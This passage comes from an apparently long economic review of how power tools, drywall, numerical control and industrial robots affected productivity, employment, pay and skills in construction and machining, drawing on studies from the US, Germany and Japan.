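By contrast, Goolsbee and Syverson (2022) calculate from national statistics in *The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* that inflation-adjusted value added per construction worker was about 40 percent lower in 2020 than in 1970. Lack of investment doesn't seem to explain the decline, because capital per worker rose slightly faster in construction than in the rest of the economy.

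Much of the dispute is about price deflators, the indexes that statisticians use to convert spending into quantities. If spending on buildings doubles and the index also doubles, measured output stays the same. But if part of the price increase paid for better buildings, output rose. From 1970 the construction deflator rose by 5.5 percent a year, while the deflator for the whole economy rose by 3.4 percent. When Goolsbee and Syverson used the whole-economy deflator for construction, its productivity grew almost as fast as productivity elsewhere. They don't recommend this, since construction prices may really have risen faster.

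Economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics built separate indexes for different types of construction and, according to ENR, found productivity gains. Goolsbee and Syverson describe these gains as modest and limited to some types. Goldman Sachs argues that the usual indexes miss improvements in housing quality, according to a summary by ICBA, a Canadian contractors' association. But in *Reexamining Lackluster Productivity Growth in Construction*, Garcia and Molloy (2023) estimated how large the missed improvements could be and concluded that productivity growth was weak even on generous assumptions.

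Counting houses avoids the need for a deflator. Goolsbee and Syverson found that builders of single-family homes completed an average of 2.63 homes a year per employee in the early 1990s and 2.35 in the late 2010s. The homes got bigger, so floor area per employee grew, but only by about 0.5 percent a year. Housing accounts for around 42 percent of US construction spending, according to Potter (2025). These counts are a poor measure of individual trades, though, because official statistics put most electrical, plumbing and carpentry subcontractors in a separate industry from home builders.

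Output per hour can rise in many activities while productivity in the whole sector stagnates. The 200 activities are not weighted by how common they are, so a large gain in grading counts as much as a tiny one in wiring. The manuals also describe a crew working under normal conditions, while the national figures include delays, mistakes and time spent waiting for other trades. Haas and colleagues studied observers' records of what workers were doing at particular moments on 72 building projects in Austin, Texas, over about 25 years. Workers spent between 41 and 61 percent of their time on direct work, such as placing concrete, and the share showed no lasting improvement. They spent the rest fetching materials, getting instructions, resting or waiting, and faster tools do not prevent waits caused by late deliveries.

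Prices also matter for employment, because the productivity effect works only if customers pay less. If the construction deflator is even roughly right, buildings became more expensive relative to other things for 50 years. Whatever tools saved on particular tasks, customers didn't get cheaper buildings, so the savings had little chance to increase demand for tradespeople.

### Carpenters with saws and nail guns

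The carpenter guides a power saw by hand, as with other handheld power tools. A compressed-air nail gun takes over slightly more of the work by driving each nail in one stroke, so Goodrum counts it as a gain in machine control as well as power. The carpenter still has to know where the nail goes and whether the wall is straight.

Haas and colleagues traced the manual's entry for framing house walls. The entry was based on power tools from the start, so it can't show what happened when carpenters first gave up handsaws. The standard rate stayed at about 710 board feet of timber a day from 1960 to 1983, then rose by 31 percent to about 930. Nail guns came into use in the 1980s and may have contributed, but if new tools were the main cause, equipment costs should have risen first, and they didn't. In 1996 the manual listed nail guns as a separate method for the first time, at 1,100 board feet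 a day.

That last step is a gain of about 18 percent, but it saves little time on a whole house. The outside walls of an average house took 1,000 to 1,600 board feet, so at these rates the nail gun saved a two-person crew roughly a sixth to a quarter of a day. Even if the builder passed on the whole saving, it would hardly have changed the price of the house or the number of houses people ordered. Carpenters' hours on each house fell slightly, and any growth in their total work had to come from other causes.

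Carpenters' daily pay, adjusted for inflation, fell by 18 percent between 1974 and 1996. The tools may not be the cause, because pay fell further for labourers who dug trenches by hand. Their real pay dropped by 40 percent between 1970 and 1996, although they still worked mainly with a spade and their output per day hadn't changed. Haas and colleagues link the general fall in construction pay partly to the decline of unions, whose share of the workforce fell from about 70 percent in the 1970s to 20 percent in the 1990s.

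In *A Micro Level Analysis of the Relationship Between Changes in Equipment Technology and Wages*, Goodrum and Gangwar (2002) looked for a link between changes in tools and pay across 100 activities. Real pay fell in most of them between 1976 and 1998, by an average of about $20 a day in 1990 prices. Where machines had taken over more of the control, the fall was more than 150 percent larger than elsewhere. Where tools had gained functions or gave the operator more information, the fall was over 60 percent smaller. They suggest that greater machine control made work simpler, while the added functions and information required new skills.

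This fits the theory that pay depends on how much expertise the remaining tasks require, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. A carpenter generally earns the same wage for framing a wall as for hanging a ceiling, so 100 activities don't provide 100 separate wages. The same pattern would also appear if machines happened to take over more control in work done by carpenters and labourers, whose pay was falling for other reasons. A drilling robot would also combine both kinds of change, since it controls the drill but requires someone to handle digital plans.

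In the 1990s, construction had less formal training than any other major sector. Haas and colleagues attribute this mainly to the growth of non-union work and to contractors' reluctance to train people who might soon work for someone else, and not to power tools.

### Painters with spray guns and plasterers facing drywall

A spray gun replaces brushwork, the most visible part of a painter's job, but not the cleaning, scraping and filling. It also adds some masking, because spray drifts onto windows and floors. It saves the most time on large empty surfaces, such as the walls of a new warehouse, and much less in a furnished house. Painting also has a large repair market, since paint wears out and owners can choose how often to renew it. Cheaper painting could bring in more work there than cheaper framing does for carpenters. But rollers, which are also much faster than brushes, became common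 at around the same time, so it is hard to separate the spray gun's effect on painters' numbers, pay or training.

Plasterers' work changed because of a new material, drywall, rather than a faster tool. Traditionally, lathers fixed strips of wood or metal mesh to the frame, and plasterers covered them with several coats of wet plaster, letting each one set before adding the next. Drywall comes in flat, factory-made sheets, which workers fasten to the frame before covering the joints with tape and a thin filler. The finishing still takes skill, but workers no longer need the plasterer's main skill, making a large wall flat and smooth by hand.

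Drywall became the usual interior wall in new American houses after the Second World War. Plasterers still did repairs, decorative work and exterior stucco, but their trade became much smaller than drywall installation. In unionised construction, carpenters generally hung the sheets and members of the painters' union finished the joints. The lathers' union merged into the carpenters' union in 1979. Much of the work on interior walls thus went to people with different or shorter training, as had happened when factories replaced blacksmiths.

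Goodrum's study of building materials suggests that changes in materials can raise productivity by moving preparation off site or making the materials lighter. Among 100 activities between 1977 and 2004, output per hour rose by 24 percent where more of the preparation had moved off site, compared with 8 percent elsewhere. It rose by 49 percent where materials had become lighter, though only eight activities were in that group. A factory-made panel can remove a carpenter's task from the site, whereas a nail gun only speeds it up. Tradespeople with robots face the same risk, since a drilling robot is no use to an electrician if ceilings arrive with the anchors already in place.

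### Whether union rules slowed adoption

Some unions tried to keep work for their members by restricting tools and materials. Local branches of the painters' union banned or limited spray guns, citing health as well as jobs. Carpenters in Philadelphia had an agreement that let them refuse doors cut and fitted in a factory. When a contractor ordered about 3,600 of these doors for a housing project, the carpenters wouldn't hang them, and the contractor switched to blank doors that carpenters fitted on site. In 1967 the Supreme Court ruled that the agreement was lawful because its purpose was to preserve the carpenters' traditional work.

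Rules like these can delay a machine on particular sites, but it's less clear that they held back the whole industry. The classic study, William Haber and Harold Levinson's *Labor Relations and Productivity in the Building Trades* (1956), comes from a time when building unions were strong. The unions' later decline provides a rough test, because if work rules had been the main obstacle, productivity should have grown faster as non-union contractors took over. National productivity kept falling, and the manuals show almost no gain in electrical work, though Haas and colleagues think weaker barriers between trades helped.

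The test is rough because the decline of unions also made labour cheaper, which reduces what a contractor saves by buying a machine. Haas and colleagues mention other obstacles unrelated to unions, including local differences in standards and the risk of trying an unproven machine. A firm that takes the risk may also gain little, since rivals can copy it once the machine is shown to work.

### Building cycles and changing job titles

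The ups and downs of construction can hide the effect of a tool. In a recession, contractors lay off less skilled workers first and keep the best and highest paid. Haas and colleagues found that the real labour cost of framing tended to rise when builders started fewer houses, even though the manual's output figure stayed the same. A researcher who compared carpenters' pay just before and just after nail guns arrived might be measuring which carpenters still had jobs. The choice of years also matters, and Goodrum acknowledges that 1976, the starting point for the 200 activities, was a year of stagnation and spare capacity.

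Occupational counts can also mislead when a new material moves work from one trade to another. When drywall replaced plaster, the number of plasterers fell, but some of the new work went to people the census counted as carpenters or painters. Those trades could appear to grow even if demand for carpentry and painting had not increased. Counting everyone who finishes interior walls would show total employment in that work better, but it would hide what happened to the plasterers.

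The biggest gap in these histories is the lack of a comparison group. Power tools spread to almost every building site within a few decades, so there is no similar set of carpenters who went without them. At best, the histories can compare tasks that changed with tasks that didn't, as Haas and colleagues did with soil compaction and hand-dug trenches.

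## Studies inside machine shops that adopted numerical control

With numerical control (NC), the machinist no longer guides the tool, whereas a carpenter still guides a nail gun. Machine shops are therefore a closer precedent for drilling robots than any power tool. Because shops adopted NC over several decades, researchers can also compare shops that had it with shops that did not yet, a comparison that histories of the building trades lack. *How Does Information Technology Affect Productivity?* (Bartel, Ichniowski and Shaw, 2007) examines American valve manufacturing in detail. About a quarter of the plants surveyed had a computer-controlled (CNC) machine by 1980, and nearly 90 percent had one by 2002.

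### How a machinist makes a part

Suppose a customer sends a machine shop the drawing of a steel valve body with a hole through the middle and a thread at each end. Under hand control, one machinist can do all the work. The machinist reads the drawing, decides which surfaces to cut first, and chooses the cutting tools and speeds. Cutting the surfaces in the wrong order can leave nothing to clamp for the later cuts. The machinist then clamps the steel and moves the tool by turning handwheels, measuring the part between cuts and removing a little more where needed. Making a second valve body takes almost as much handwork as making the first.

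Under NC, someone makes most of these decisions before cutting starts and writes them into a program. Someone then sets up the machine by fixing the steel in place, filling a rack with cutting tools and entering the steel's position in the controller. In the valve plants, operators then "qualified" the job by making a test part, measuring it and correcting the program. For the rest of the batch, they mainly had to load steel, watch for trouble and check the results.

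| Step | Hand control | Numerical control |
|---|---|---|
| Read the drawing and plan the cuts | Machinist | Programmer or machinist |
| Write the program | Not needed | Programmer or machinist |
| Set up the machine | Machinist | Machinist or set-up specialist |
| Guide each cut | Machinist | Machine |
| Correct errors | Machinist, during the cutting | Machinist or programmer, after a test part |
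| Load and watch | Machinist | Machinist or a less-trained operator |

NC therefore moved much of the skilled work from making each part to setting up each batch. A batch of 1,000 parts needs very little skilled time per part, but a batch of five still needs a full set-up. At one valve plant that gave Bartel and colleagues its records, the median set-up took 495 minutes and the average run took 46 minutes.

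### Whether managers chose NC to gain control

Once planning is separate from cutting, a manager can give the planning to someone other than the machinist. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), a history first published in 1984, argues that managers favoured NC partly because it let them move control of production from the shop floor to the office. Noble sees technology as offering a range of possibilities, from which the people with power over its development choose.

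Noble's main evidence is industry's rejection of record-playback, a rival to numerical control. The machine recorded a worker's movements and then played them back, according to EBSCO, a reference publisher. A machinist made the first part by hand, and the recording served as the program for the rest, so the skilled worker was also the programmer. Noble argues that industry rejected equally promising methods because they left control with skilled workers.

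There were also technical reasons to prefer NC. *Automation After the Assembly Line* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) traces the first NC machine to an MIT laboratory in the early 1950s. The US Air Force paid for it because it wanted helicopter rotor parts that even skilled machinists struggled to make precisely enough. A recording of a machinist's movements would probably have been no more precise than the machinist. A program is also easier to change than a recording, since an engineer can edit one dimension without anyone making a new part by hand.

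Most shops didn't need that much precision, and few could afford it. In the late 1950s, NC was largely confined to aircraft makers, whose government contracts often covered their costs plus a profit. This supports Noble's claim that military money steered the technology. But Japanese toolmakers, with their government's support, then designed cheaper and less precise NC machines for ordinary metalworking, and by the early 1970s they were the leading producers. American managers' wish for control can't easily explain why Japanese toolmakers also chose NC.

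In an exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, two of Noble's critics also questioned his bleak picture of how far NC had weakened machinists. Kuttner, the president of a tool-and-die company, wrote that large bureaucratic plants held less than 10 percent of installed NC machines and that NC was mainly a tool for job shops, which make small batches to order. James Fallows, who had reviewed the book, admired its history but thought it overstated how much automation "deskilled" workers. Even if managers wanted more control, only evidence from the shops can show whether they got it.

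### Who writes the program

The US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), a research agency of Congress, visited three large manufacturers and seven small metalworking shops in the early 1980s. OTA's *The Effects of Programmable Automation on the Work Environment* (1984) reports that running a numerically controlled machine at these firms was less challenging than running a conventional one, but that maintenance had become more challenging. OTA concluded that the technology did not require any particular division of work.

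The seven small shops had between 10 and 200 employees, and their typical batches ranged from 50 to 500 parts. Size might matter because a small shop may have few office staff who could take over the programming. One shop had 16 employees, 15 of whom worked on the shop floor. Employment was stable or growing in most of the shops, although one had only about half as many workers as in the late 1960s. OTA deliberately chose advanced users, so their experience doesn't show how NC affected small shops in general.

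Maryellen Kelley's national survey of production managers in 1986–87 covered many plants in 21 industries. Kelley (1990), in *New Process Technology, Job Design, and Work Organization*, found that small plants belonging to small firms gave blue-collar workers the most opportunity to program, even after allowing for differences in technology and products. One likely reason is that a small shop can't keep a full-time programmer busy. In many plants, white-collar and blue-collar workers shared the programming, as Kelley (1989) describes in *Alternative Forms of Work Organization Under Programmable Automation*.

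Martin and Beach (1992), in *Technical and Symbolic Knowledge in CNC Machining*, studied 45 machinists, operators and engineers and found that those who had trained on the job were less likely to program. A shop can therefore allow its machinists to program and still have few who do. Construction firms could face the same problem if site robots required electricians to edit digital building models.

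A shop can let machinists program without losing efficiency. Kelley (1994), in *Productivity and Information Technology*, compared 584 plants and found that programmable machines were significantly more efficient than conventional ones. The plants that used them most efficiently had more machines per worker and let production workers do more of the programming. Unionised plants were also more efficient than non-union ones. Because the study compared different plants, its results could also arise if well-run plants were more willing to trust their machinists with programming. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that a plant must take planning away from machinists to get the most from NC.

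### What happened in the valve plants

In 2002 and 2003, Bartel and colleagues surveyed 212 US valve plants with more than 20 employees, about half of all such plants in the country. They asked managers how long the plant's main product took to make in 1997 and in 2002. Comparing the same product in both years avoids mistaking a switch to simpler valves for a gain in productivity.

The paper reports average reductions of 68 percent in set-up time, 37 percent in running time and 33 percent in inspection time. These figures seem to be log changes, because the paper uses percentages and log changes interchangeably elsewhere. If so, the actual reductions are about 49, 31 and 28 percent. A third of the plants in the analysis reported no change in set-up time.

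To test whether better machines were responsible, Bartel and colleagues looked at how many CNC machines each product needed. An advanced machine can cut at more angles and hold more tools, so it can do the work of several older ones. At one plant they visited, a typical product needed seven machines in 1980 and two in 2002. Among plants that reduced the number of machines, the typical reduction was associated with about 34 percent less set-up time and 21 percent less running time.

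Each technology was linked to gains only in its own stage of production. Plants with new CNC machines had shorter set-up and running times but not faster inspection, while those with new automatic sensors had faster inspection alone. These plants may also have had better managers, but better management would probably have sped up every stage. Plants that introduced technical training had additional reductions in set-up and running times.

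Shorter set-ups made small batches cheaper, and plants that bought CNC machines were more likely to move towards custom valves. Across all plants, 24.5 percent reported that catalogue orders made up a smaller share of their orders than in 1997, and 13 percent reported a larger share. Managers explained that production of standard valves was moving to lower-wage countries. For these plants, flexibility was a way to keep work in the United States as well as to cut costs.

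Most managers said operators now needed more skill in mathematics, computing, programming, problem solving and engineering. Plants that had bought new CNC machines were more likely to report increases in all of these skills except mathematics. But only 5 percent of plants required operators to have completed an apprenticeship, while 71 percent asked for a high school diploma. The operator's job could therefore become more demanding and still require much less training than the machinist's job it had partly replaced.

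The effect on jobs was less favourable. Between 1997 and 2002, plants that bought new CNC machines gained an average of one CNC operator and lost 14 other production workers. Plants that didn't buy any had no significant change in either group. In 2002, the average plant had 96 shop-floor workers, 25 of whom were CNC operators.

Bartel and colleagues conclude that CNC replaced routine machining skills and complemented problem solving. Their figures show that it replaced workers on the shop floor as a whole, even though the operators of the new machines kept their jobs. The count of 14 lost jobs doesn't separate skilled machinists on manual machines from less-skilled workers, so some of those jobs may have belonged to skilled machinists. The survey also left out plants that had closed by 2002, and it couldn't track whether workers who left found machining jobs elsewhere.

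### Why the studies disagree about skill

In *Numerically Controlled Machine Tools and Worker Skills*, Keefe (1991) found that numerical control (NC) had almost no effect on skill. He used wage surveys of American machinery makers to follow 57 machining jobs over 30 years as NC spread. Depending on how he measured skill, the average level either fell by 1 percent or didn't change significantly. He concluded that the results didn't support the view that NC raises skill or the view that it destroys it.

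Boustan and colleagues nevertheless say Keefe's study shows that shops replaced machinists with machine tenders, who load and watch machines. They also quote his list of the jobs that CNC displaced, which includes skilled setters and semi-skilled machine operators. If shops lost both kinds of job, average skill could stay about the same while many skilled people lost work. Average skill also doesn't measure how many people a trade employs.

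Doms, Dunne and Troske found in *Workers, Wages, and Technology* (1997) that American factories with many advanced technologies, including NC, employed more educated workers and paid higher wages. But when they followed factories over time, adopting the technologies had little connection with any rise in workers' skills. The adopters already had more skilled workforces, so researchers who surveyed them only after adoption could easily have credited the machines with the higher pay.

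More recent data show the same problem with firm size. *Advanced Technology Adoption* (2023) reports that US firms using technologies such as robots and artificial intelligence were already larger and growing faster before those technologies became widely available. A contractor with a drilling robot and a growing workforce may likewise have been growing anyway.

Much of the disagreement among these three studies comes from measuring different things, and all three results can be true of the same shop. Bartel and colleagues found that CNC operators needed to know more than before. Keefe averaged skill across many jobs, so gains in some could cancel losses in others. Doms and colleagues looked at the whole factory, where machinists may be a small minority.

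The studies also cover different periods. In the era of punched tape, a programmer usually prepared the tape away from the machine, and the operator had few ways to change it. By the late 1990s, the controls on new machines guided operators through programming at the machine. OTA compared early NC with hand control, while many of the valve plants were replacing older CNC machines with better ones. The valve study therefore provides little evidence of what machinists lost when NC first replaced hand control.

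None of these studies measures total demand for machinists, which would include any jobs lost at rival shops. Boustan and colleagues also compared whole industries, rival shops included, and found that total employment rose where exposure to CNC was greater, with gains for college graduates and losses for less-educated workers.

### One machinist minding several machines

Someone who looks after several CNC machines at once is the nearest precedent for a tradesperson with a robot fleet. The number of machines that one person can keep busy is

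n = (a + t)/(a + b)

Here, a is the number of minutes the operator spends loading a machine while it is stopped, and t is the number of minutes it then runs unattended. While the machine runs, the operator spends another b minutes on tasks such as walking over and checking the last part. Each cycle therefore takes a + t minutes and uses a + b minutes of the operator's time.

Suppose each part takes 5 minutes to load and 25 to machine, and the operator's other tasks take 1 minute. One operator can then run n = 30/6 = 5 machines. Each part uses 6 minutes of the operator's paid time, compared with 30 if every machine had its own operator. Customers would have to order five times as many parts to keep operators' total hours the same.

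Frequent stoppages and long walks between machines both reduce n. If the operator spends an average of 4 minutes per part clearing chips and replacing broken tools while the machine stands still, n falls to 34/10, or 3.4. If instead the machines are so far apart that the operator's other time rises from 1 minute to 5, n falls to 30/10, or 3. With both problems, n is 34/14, or about 2.4.

The formula also assumes that the machines finish at even intervals. If five machines needed their 5 minutes of loading at random times, two or more would need it at once about a fifth of the time, and all but one would have to wait. Robots on a building site would probably stop less predictably than machine tools in a workshop, and they could be on different floors.

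Operators' spare time is harder to use when it comes in short gaps. An operator with three machines instead of five has 12 free minutes in every 30, but if the machines finish at even intervals, those minutes come in gaps of 4. In Cutting Tool Engineering's *Human Touch*, the machinist Kosiarski complains that it is hard to concentrate on writing programs while running a machine. An electrician who has to tend a drilling robot every few minutes might have similar trouble with wiring, where an interruption can lead to a mistake.

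Shops may assign fewer machines to each worker than the formula allows. The valve plants that bought CNC machines had 1.4 CNC operators per machine in both 1997 and 2002. Bartel and colleagues take this to mean about one operator per machine at any time, since some plants ran several shifts. The plants saved labour mainly by using fewer machines for each product and spending less time on each machine. Kelley's finding that the most efficient plants had more machines per worker suggests that some shops could have assigned more machines to each worker.

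*Where Is Automation in Manufacturing Headed?*, an opinion piece in Science for the People, a magazine for politically active scientists, argues that an operator who tends several machines has less influence over what each one does. This is likely if the operator only loads the machines, but less likely if the operator also writes the programs and sets up the machines, as in many small shops.

### Machinists and loading robots today

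After some 70 years of numerical control, machinists' median pay is still about 15 percent above the median for all occupations, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects only about 2,900 more jobs by 2035. Cutting Tool Engineering reports that automation in small and medium-sized shops has increased the need for people with broad skills. Employers there want someone who can write a program and judge how the metal is cutting.

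Control of the work is still an issue. Myers followed machinists whose employer installed software that logs when machines stand idle. The machinists got the supplier's support staff to change settings, such as the categories for stoppages, but couldn't resolve their larger concerns about surveillance and access to the data. Software for supervising a robot fleet could similarly record how quickly an electrician responds to each robot.

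Small shops can automate gradually. In 1992 the US standards agency NIST noted that a shop could add computer control to a manual milling machine for a fifth of the price of a comparable new CNC machine. Job shops can now also buy a robot arm that loads a CNC machine. A worker fills a tray with pieces of metal, and the arm loads each one into the machine and removes the finished part. If each part takes 26 minutes, including 1 minute to swap parts, a tray of 20 keeps the machine running for almost nine hours, enough to run overnight.

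In the machine-minding example, such a robot removes the operator's 5 minutes of loading. If filling the tray takes 1 minute per part and other tasks still take 1 minute, n rises from 5 to 26/2, or 13. This calculation leaves out set-ups, which matter a great deal in a job shop. The table shows the effect of adding a 250-minute set-up for each batch, which the operator does with the machine stopped.

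| Size of batch | Machines per operator, loading by hand | Machines per operator, with loading robots |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up ignored | 5 | 13 |
| 500 parts | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 50 parts | 3.2 | 4.4 |

With batches of 50, the loading robot lets each operator run only about 40 percent more machines. The real gain could be smaller, because someone also has to set up the robot for each new part. Loading robots are therefore most useful to shops with long runs or machines that are quick to set up.

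Robots that load machine tools also change who does the work. Loading is one of the simplest jobs in a machine shop, so automating it leaves experienced machinists with more programming and set-up work and trainees with less to do. Shops that still want to train machinists would have to let beginners practise set-ups earlier, even though their mistakes can break a tool or spoil a batch.

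## Comparisons of industries and regions

Suppose two machine shops in the same town employ 20 people each. One buys CNC machines, takes work from the other and grows to 25 people, while the other shrinks to 10. A researcher who visits only the first shop sees five new jobs, but the town has lost five machining jobs overall. If five of the people who left then find work at a plastics factory, total employment in the town is unchanged.

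Statistics for a whole industry include the rivals that shrink or close, but leave out people who have left the industry. Statistics for a region also include people who move to another industry, but they leave out rivals and customers in other regions.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate at this scale. When airlines order more planes, aircraft makers buy machines and hire workers at the same time, so the machines can appear to create the jobs. Economists try to avoid this problem with an exposure measure, which estimates how open an industry or region is to a technology without using data on how much of it local or industry firms bought.

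### How exposed each industry was to CNC

*Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of U.S. Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2025) compares American metalworking industries from 1970 to 2007. The detailed figures below come from the working-paper version (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022, revised June 2024), which covers seven industries, including aircraft, motor vehicles and farm machinery.

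Their measure relies on CNC reaching some types of machine tool long before others. By 1976, CNC models made up half the value of Japan's lathe exports, but they didn't reach that share of its grinding machine exports until about 1992. An industry that had always used many lathes could therefore automate earlier than one that mostly used grinding machines.

For each industry, Boustan and colleagues took the share of each type of tool in its stock of machines in 1958, before CNC spread. They multiplied this by CNC's share of that tool's exports from Japan, Germany and Italy since 1971, and added up the results:

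exposure = sum over all tools of (tool's share of the industry's machines in 1958 × CNC share of that tool's exports)

Suppose that 50 percent of exported lathes and 10 percent of exported presses are CNC models. An industry whose machines were 70 percent lathes and 30 percent presses in 1958 has an exposure of 38 percent (0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 10). An industry with 45 percent lathes and 55 percent presses has an exposure of 28 percent. This gap of ten percentage points is about the same as the actual gap between the aircraft and motor vehicle industries in 1990.

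Because the measure uses foreign exports, it leaves out American toolmakers' responses to American customers. It doesn't fully exclude the influence of those customers, because the United States bought about 40 percent of Japan's machine tool exports, but Boustan and colleagues argue that Japanese toolmakers designed mainly for Japanese manufacturers. The measure also matches the available records of use fairly well. Its correlation with CNC's share of installed machines in 1973, 1978 and 1983 is 0.74.

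### Jobs in the seven industries

The table shows the changes that went with ten more points of exposure, converted from the log points in the paper to ordinary percentages.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Value added per worker | +9% |
| Labour share | −1.6 percentage points |
| All employees | −6% (not statistically significant) |
| Production workers | −11% |
| Men who didn't finish high school | −21% |
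| Men with only a high school diploma | −14% |
| Men with a college degree | +18% (borderline significant) |

The estimates imply that value added rose by about 3 percent and that the labour share fell from about 41.4 to 39.8 percent. The wage bill therefore fell by about 1 percent, too little to distinguish from no change. But pay shifted from production workers towards graduates, who probably worked as programmers, engineers or office staff. CNC looks like a substitute for production workers as a group, though the figures don't separate machinists from less-skilled production workers.

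All of these findings come from seven industries. Most of the estimates use 280 observations, one per industry per year over 40 years, which contain far less independent information than 280 unrelated observations would. When Boustan and colleagues left out precision mechanisms, the most exposed industry, they no longer found growth in graduates. They also no longer found a fall in the labour share when they allowed for import competition or for changes in the make-up of the workforce. They found higher productivity and fewer production workers in every version of the analysis.

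The result for total employment changed between drafts. In October 2022, Boustan and colleagues used a household survey and reported that a ten-point increase in exposure was associated with 25 percent more jobs, the rise cited in the discussion of machine shops. The 2024 revision uses the Census of Manufactures, which leaves out headquarters staff, and shows a small fall that could be due to chance. The reported gain for graduates also shrank, from 86 percent to 18 percent. Since total employment could have risen or fallen, the loss of production jobs is the more reliable finding.

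The 2022 draft also found that a ten-point increase in exposure was associated with a 6 percent fall in annual earnings for workers who hadn't finished high school, and a smaller, statistically insignificant fall for those with only a high school diploma. There is no sign that the less-educated workers who kept their jobs were paid more because they had become scarcer.

British evidence is more favourable. In *Anatomy of automation*, Baksy, Chandler and Lambert (2025) surveyed UK manufacturing sites and found that between 2005 and 2023 the adoption of CNC machines and robots was associated with higher employment across whole industries, counting adopters' competitors. CNC was already a mature technology by then, so the study offers little evidence about the first machinists to lose work to it. Growing demand could also have led firms both to automate and to hire.

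### Where the metalworking jobs went

To see what happened outside metalworking, Boustan and colleagues compared 722 commuting zones, areas where most residents also work, between 1970 and 2000. They calculated each zone's exposure from its mix of industries in 1970. Seattle and Detroit both had a lot of heavy manufacturing, but Seattle was more exposed because it made aircraft, while Detroit made cars.

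Where exposure rose by three more points, a typical difference between zones, the share of the population working in metalworking fell by 3.2 points more. The share working in manufacturing as a whole fell by only about 0.35 points more, because jobs in other kinds of manufacturing offset most of the loss. Men also gained jobs in wholesale and retail trade, and total employment didn't change measurably.

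Boustan and colleagues attribute about two-thirds of the average decline in metalworking employment to CNC. That share is doubtful because it is based on an average decline of 4.7 percentage points of the population, while their own results table shows 3.0. With the lower figure, CNC would account for more than the whole decline.

They conclude that workers moved from metalworking to other industries, but a comparison of zones can't track individuals. The machinist who lost a job and the person who got one at a plastics factory may have been different people. The zone results also don't show whether the new jobs paid as much as the old ones or used a machinist's skills.

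The other factories could hire partly because CNC hadn't reached them yet. Wood has irregularities and plastic responds differently to heat, so both were harder to machine automatically, and CNC came to them decades later. If CNC had spread through all of manufacturing at once, workers would have had fewer places to find work.

### Union members and men who returned to school

In the early 1970s, about 45 percent of workers in the metal industries belonged to unions. A ten-point increase in exposure to computer-controlled (CNC) machine tools was associated with about 15 percent fewer non-union jobs and no change in union jobs. This could mean that unions slowed the adoption of CNC tools or that they won job protection in return for accepting them. Boustan and colleagues favour the second explanation. When General Motors planned to install CNC tools at its plant in Linden, New Jersey, in 1984,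 the union negotiated buyouts and job guarantees rather than opposing them.

However, the estimate for union jobs is very imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of about 15 percent to a gain of about 18 percent, so union members could have lost jobs at nearly the same rate as everyone else.

Among men without a bachelor's degree whose current or most recent job was in metalworking, a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a 2.5-point rise in college enrolment, which averaged about 5 percent. About half of the rise was in full-time, four-year programmes. Machinists who become engineers may earn more, but they no longer work in the trade.

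### Industrial robots in American regions

Industrial robots spread later than CNC and mostly do different work. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo 2020) estimates the effect of these robots on American commuting zones. It uses each zone's mix of industries and the advances in robotics in each industry to predict how many robots the zone would gain. For example, if car makers nationally added 100 robots per thousand workers, a zone with 10 percent of its jobs in car making would be predicted to gain 10 robots per thousand workers from that industry, and a zone with 1 percent would be predicted to gain one.

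"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" found that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. In a region of 100,000 people, 60,000 of them employed, that would mean 60 more robots and 200 fewer jobs, or about three jobs per robot. The regions most exposed to robots had shown no unusual trends before 1990, which makes it less likely that they were already declining for other reasons.

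The 0.2-point estimate is for the whole country. Comparing zones directly gives a fall of 0.39 points. The national estimate is smaller because robots in one zone lower prices for customers in others, which supports jobs there. Comparing zones shows only how much worse one did than another, so researchers need a model of trade between zones to estimate the national effect.

A later study by the economists Chung and Lee found that the effect of robots on US employment and wages turned from negative to positive between 2005 and 2016, according to *Each Industrial Robot Installed in Recent Years Created Between 13 and 16 Jobs* (2023), a summary by the think tank ITIF. A gain of 13 to 16 jobs per robot seems too large to come only from the factory that installed it. American car making also recovered from the 2008–09 recession during this period, which could have brought robots and jobs back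 to the same places. Still, the change shows that the earlier US result may not hold for every period.

### Germany

Graetz and Michaels compared the same industries in different countries and found that robots raised productivity without affecting total employment. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, show how robots can cause large changes even when total employment is unaffected. They applied almost the same design as Acemoglu and Restrepo to 402 German regions between 1994 and 2014. They predicted Germany's robot adoption from the pattern in seven other European countries, to keep German demand out of the calculation.

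Each additional robot was associated with 1.7 fewer manufacturing jobs and 2.0 more jobs elsewhere in the region, so total employment stayed about the same. Most of the new jobs were in business services, such as IT, cleaning and security. Neither the manufacturing loss nor the gain elsewhere is quite statistically significant on the more cautious of the paper's two tests. The effect on construction employment was close to zero, so the savings from factory robots apparently did little to increase local building.

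About half of the loss of manufacturing jobs fell on people who started work after 1994. Factories in exposed regions tended to keep their existing workers and hire fewer young ones. Among workers under 30, the share with an apprenticeship qualification fell and the share with a university degree rose. In a region with the average predicted gain of 4.6 robots per thousand workers, these changes would be about 0.4 and 0.5 percentage points. They are small, but they support the earlier concern that a trade can shrink by taking on fewer apprentices while experienced workers keep their jobs.

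### Japan

*Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) compares how employment changed across industries as robot prices fell between 1978 and 2017. The price of welding robots, which makers of vehicles and other transport equipment use heavily, fell a long way, while the price of assembly robots, which electronics makers use, fell less. The paper therefore calculates a separate robot price for each industry, based on the kinds of robots that industry used at the start of the period.

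A 1 percent fall in the robot price was associated with 1.5 percent more robots and 0.44 percent more employment in the industry. Output rose by about 0.62 percent, and in most industries the price of the finished goods fell by about 0.26 percent. These estimates come from slightly different samples, but they suggest that the quantity sold rose by about 2.4 percent for each 1 percent fall in the price of the goods. This is the productivity effect, and it was large enough to create jobs.

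The effect is surprisingly large, since robots were only a small part of these industries' costs. Adachi and colleagues explain that robots became more capable as they became cheaper, so the falling price also reflects machines taking on new tasks. Alternatively, the industries with the cheapest robots may have been growing for other reasons. The result held when Adachi and colleagues left out cars and electrical machinery, the biggest users, but the study has only 13 industry groups, one of which covers everything outside manufacturing.

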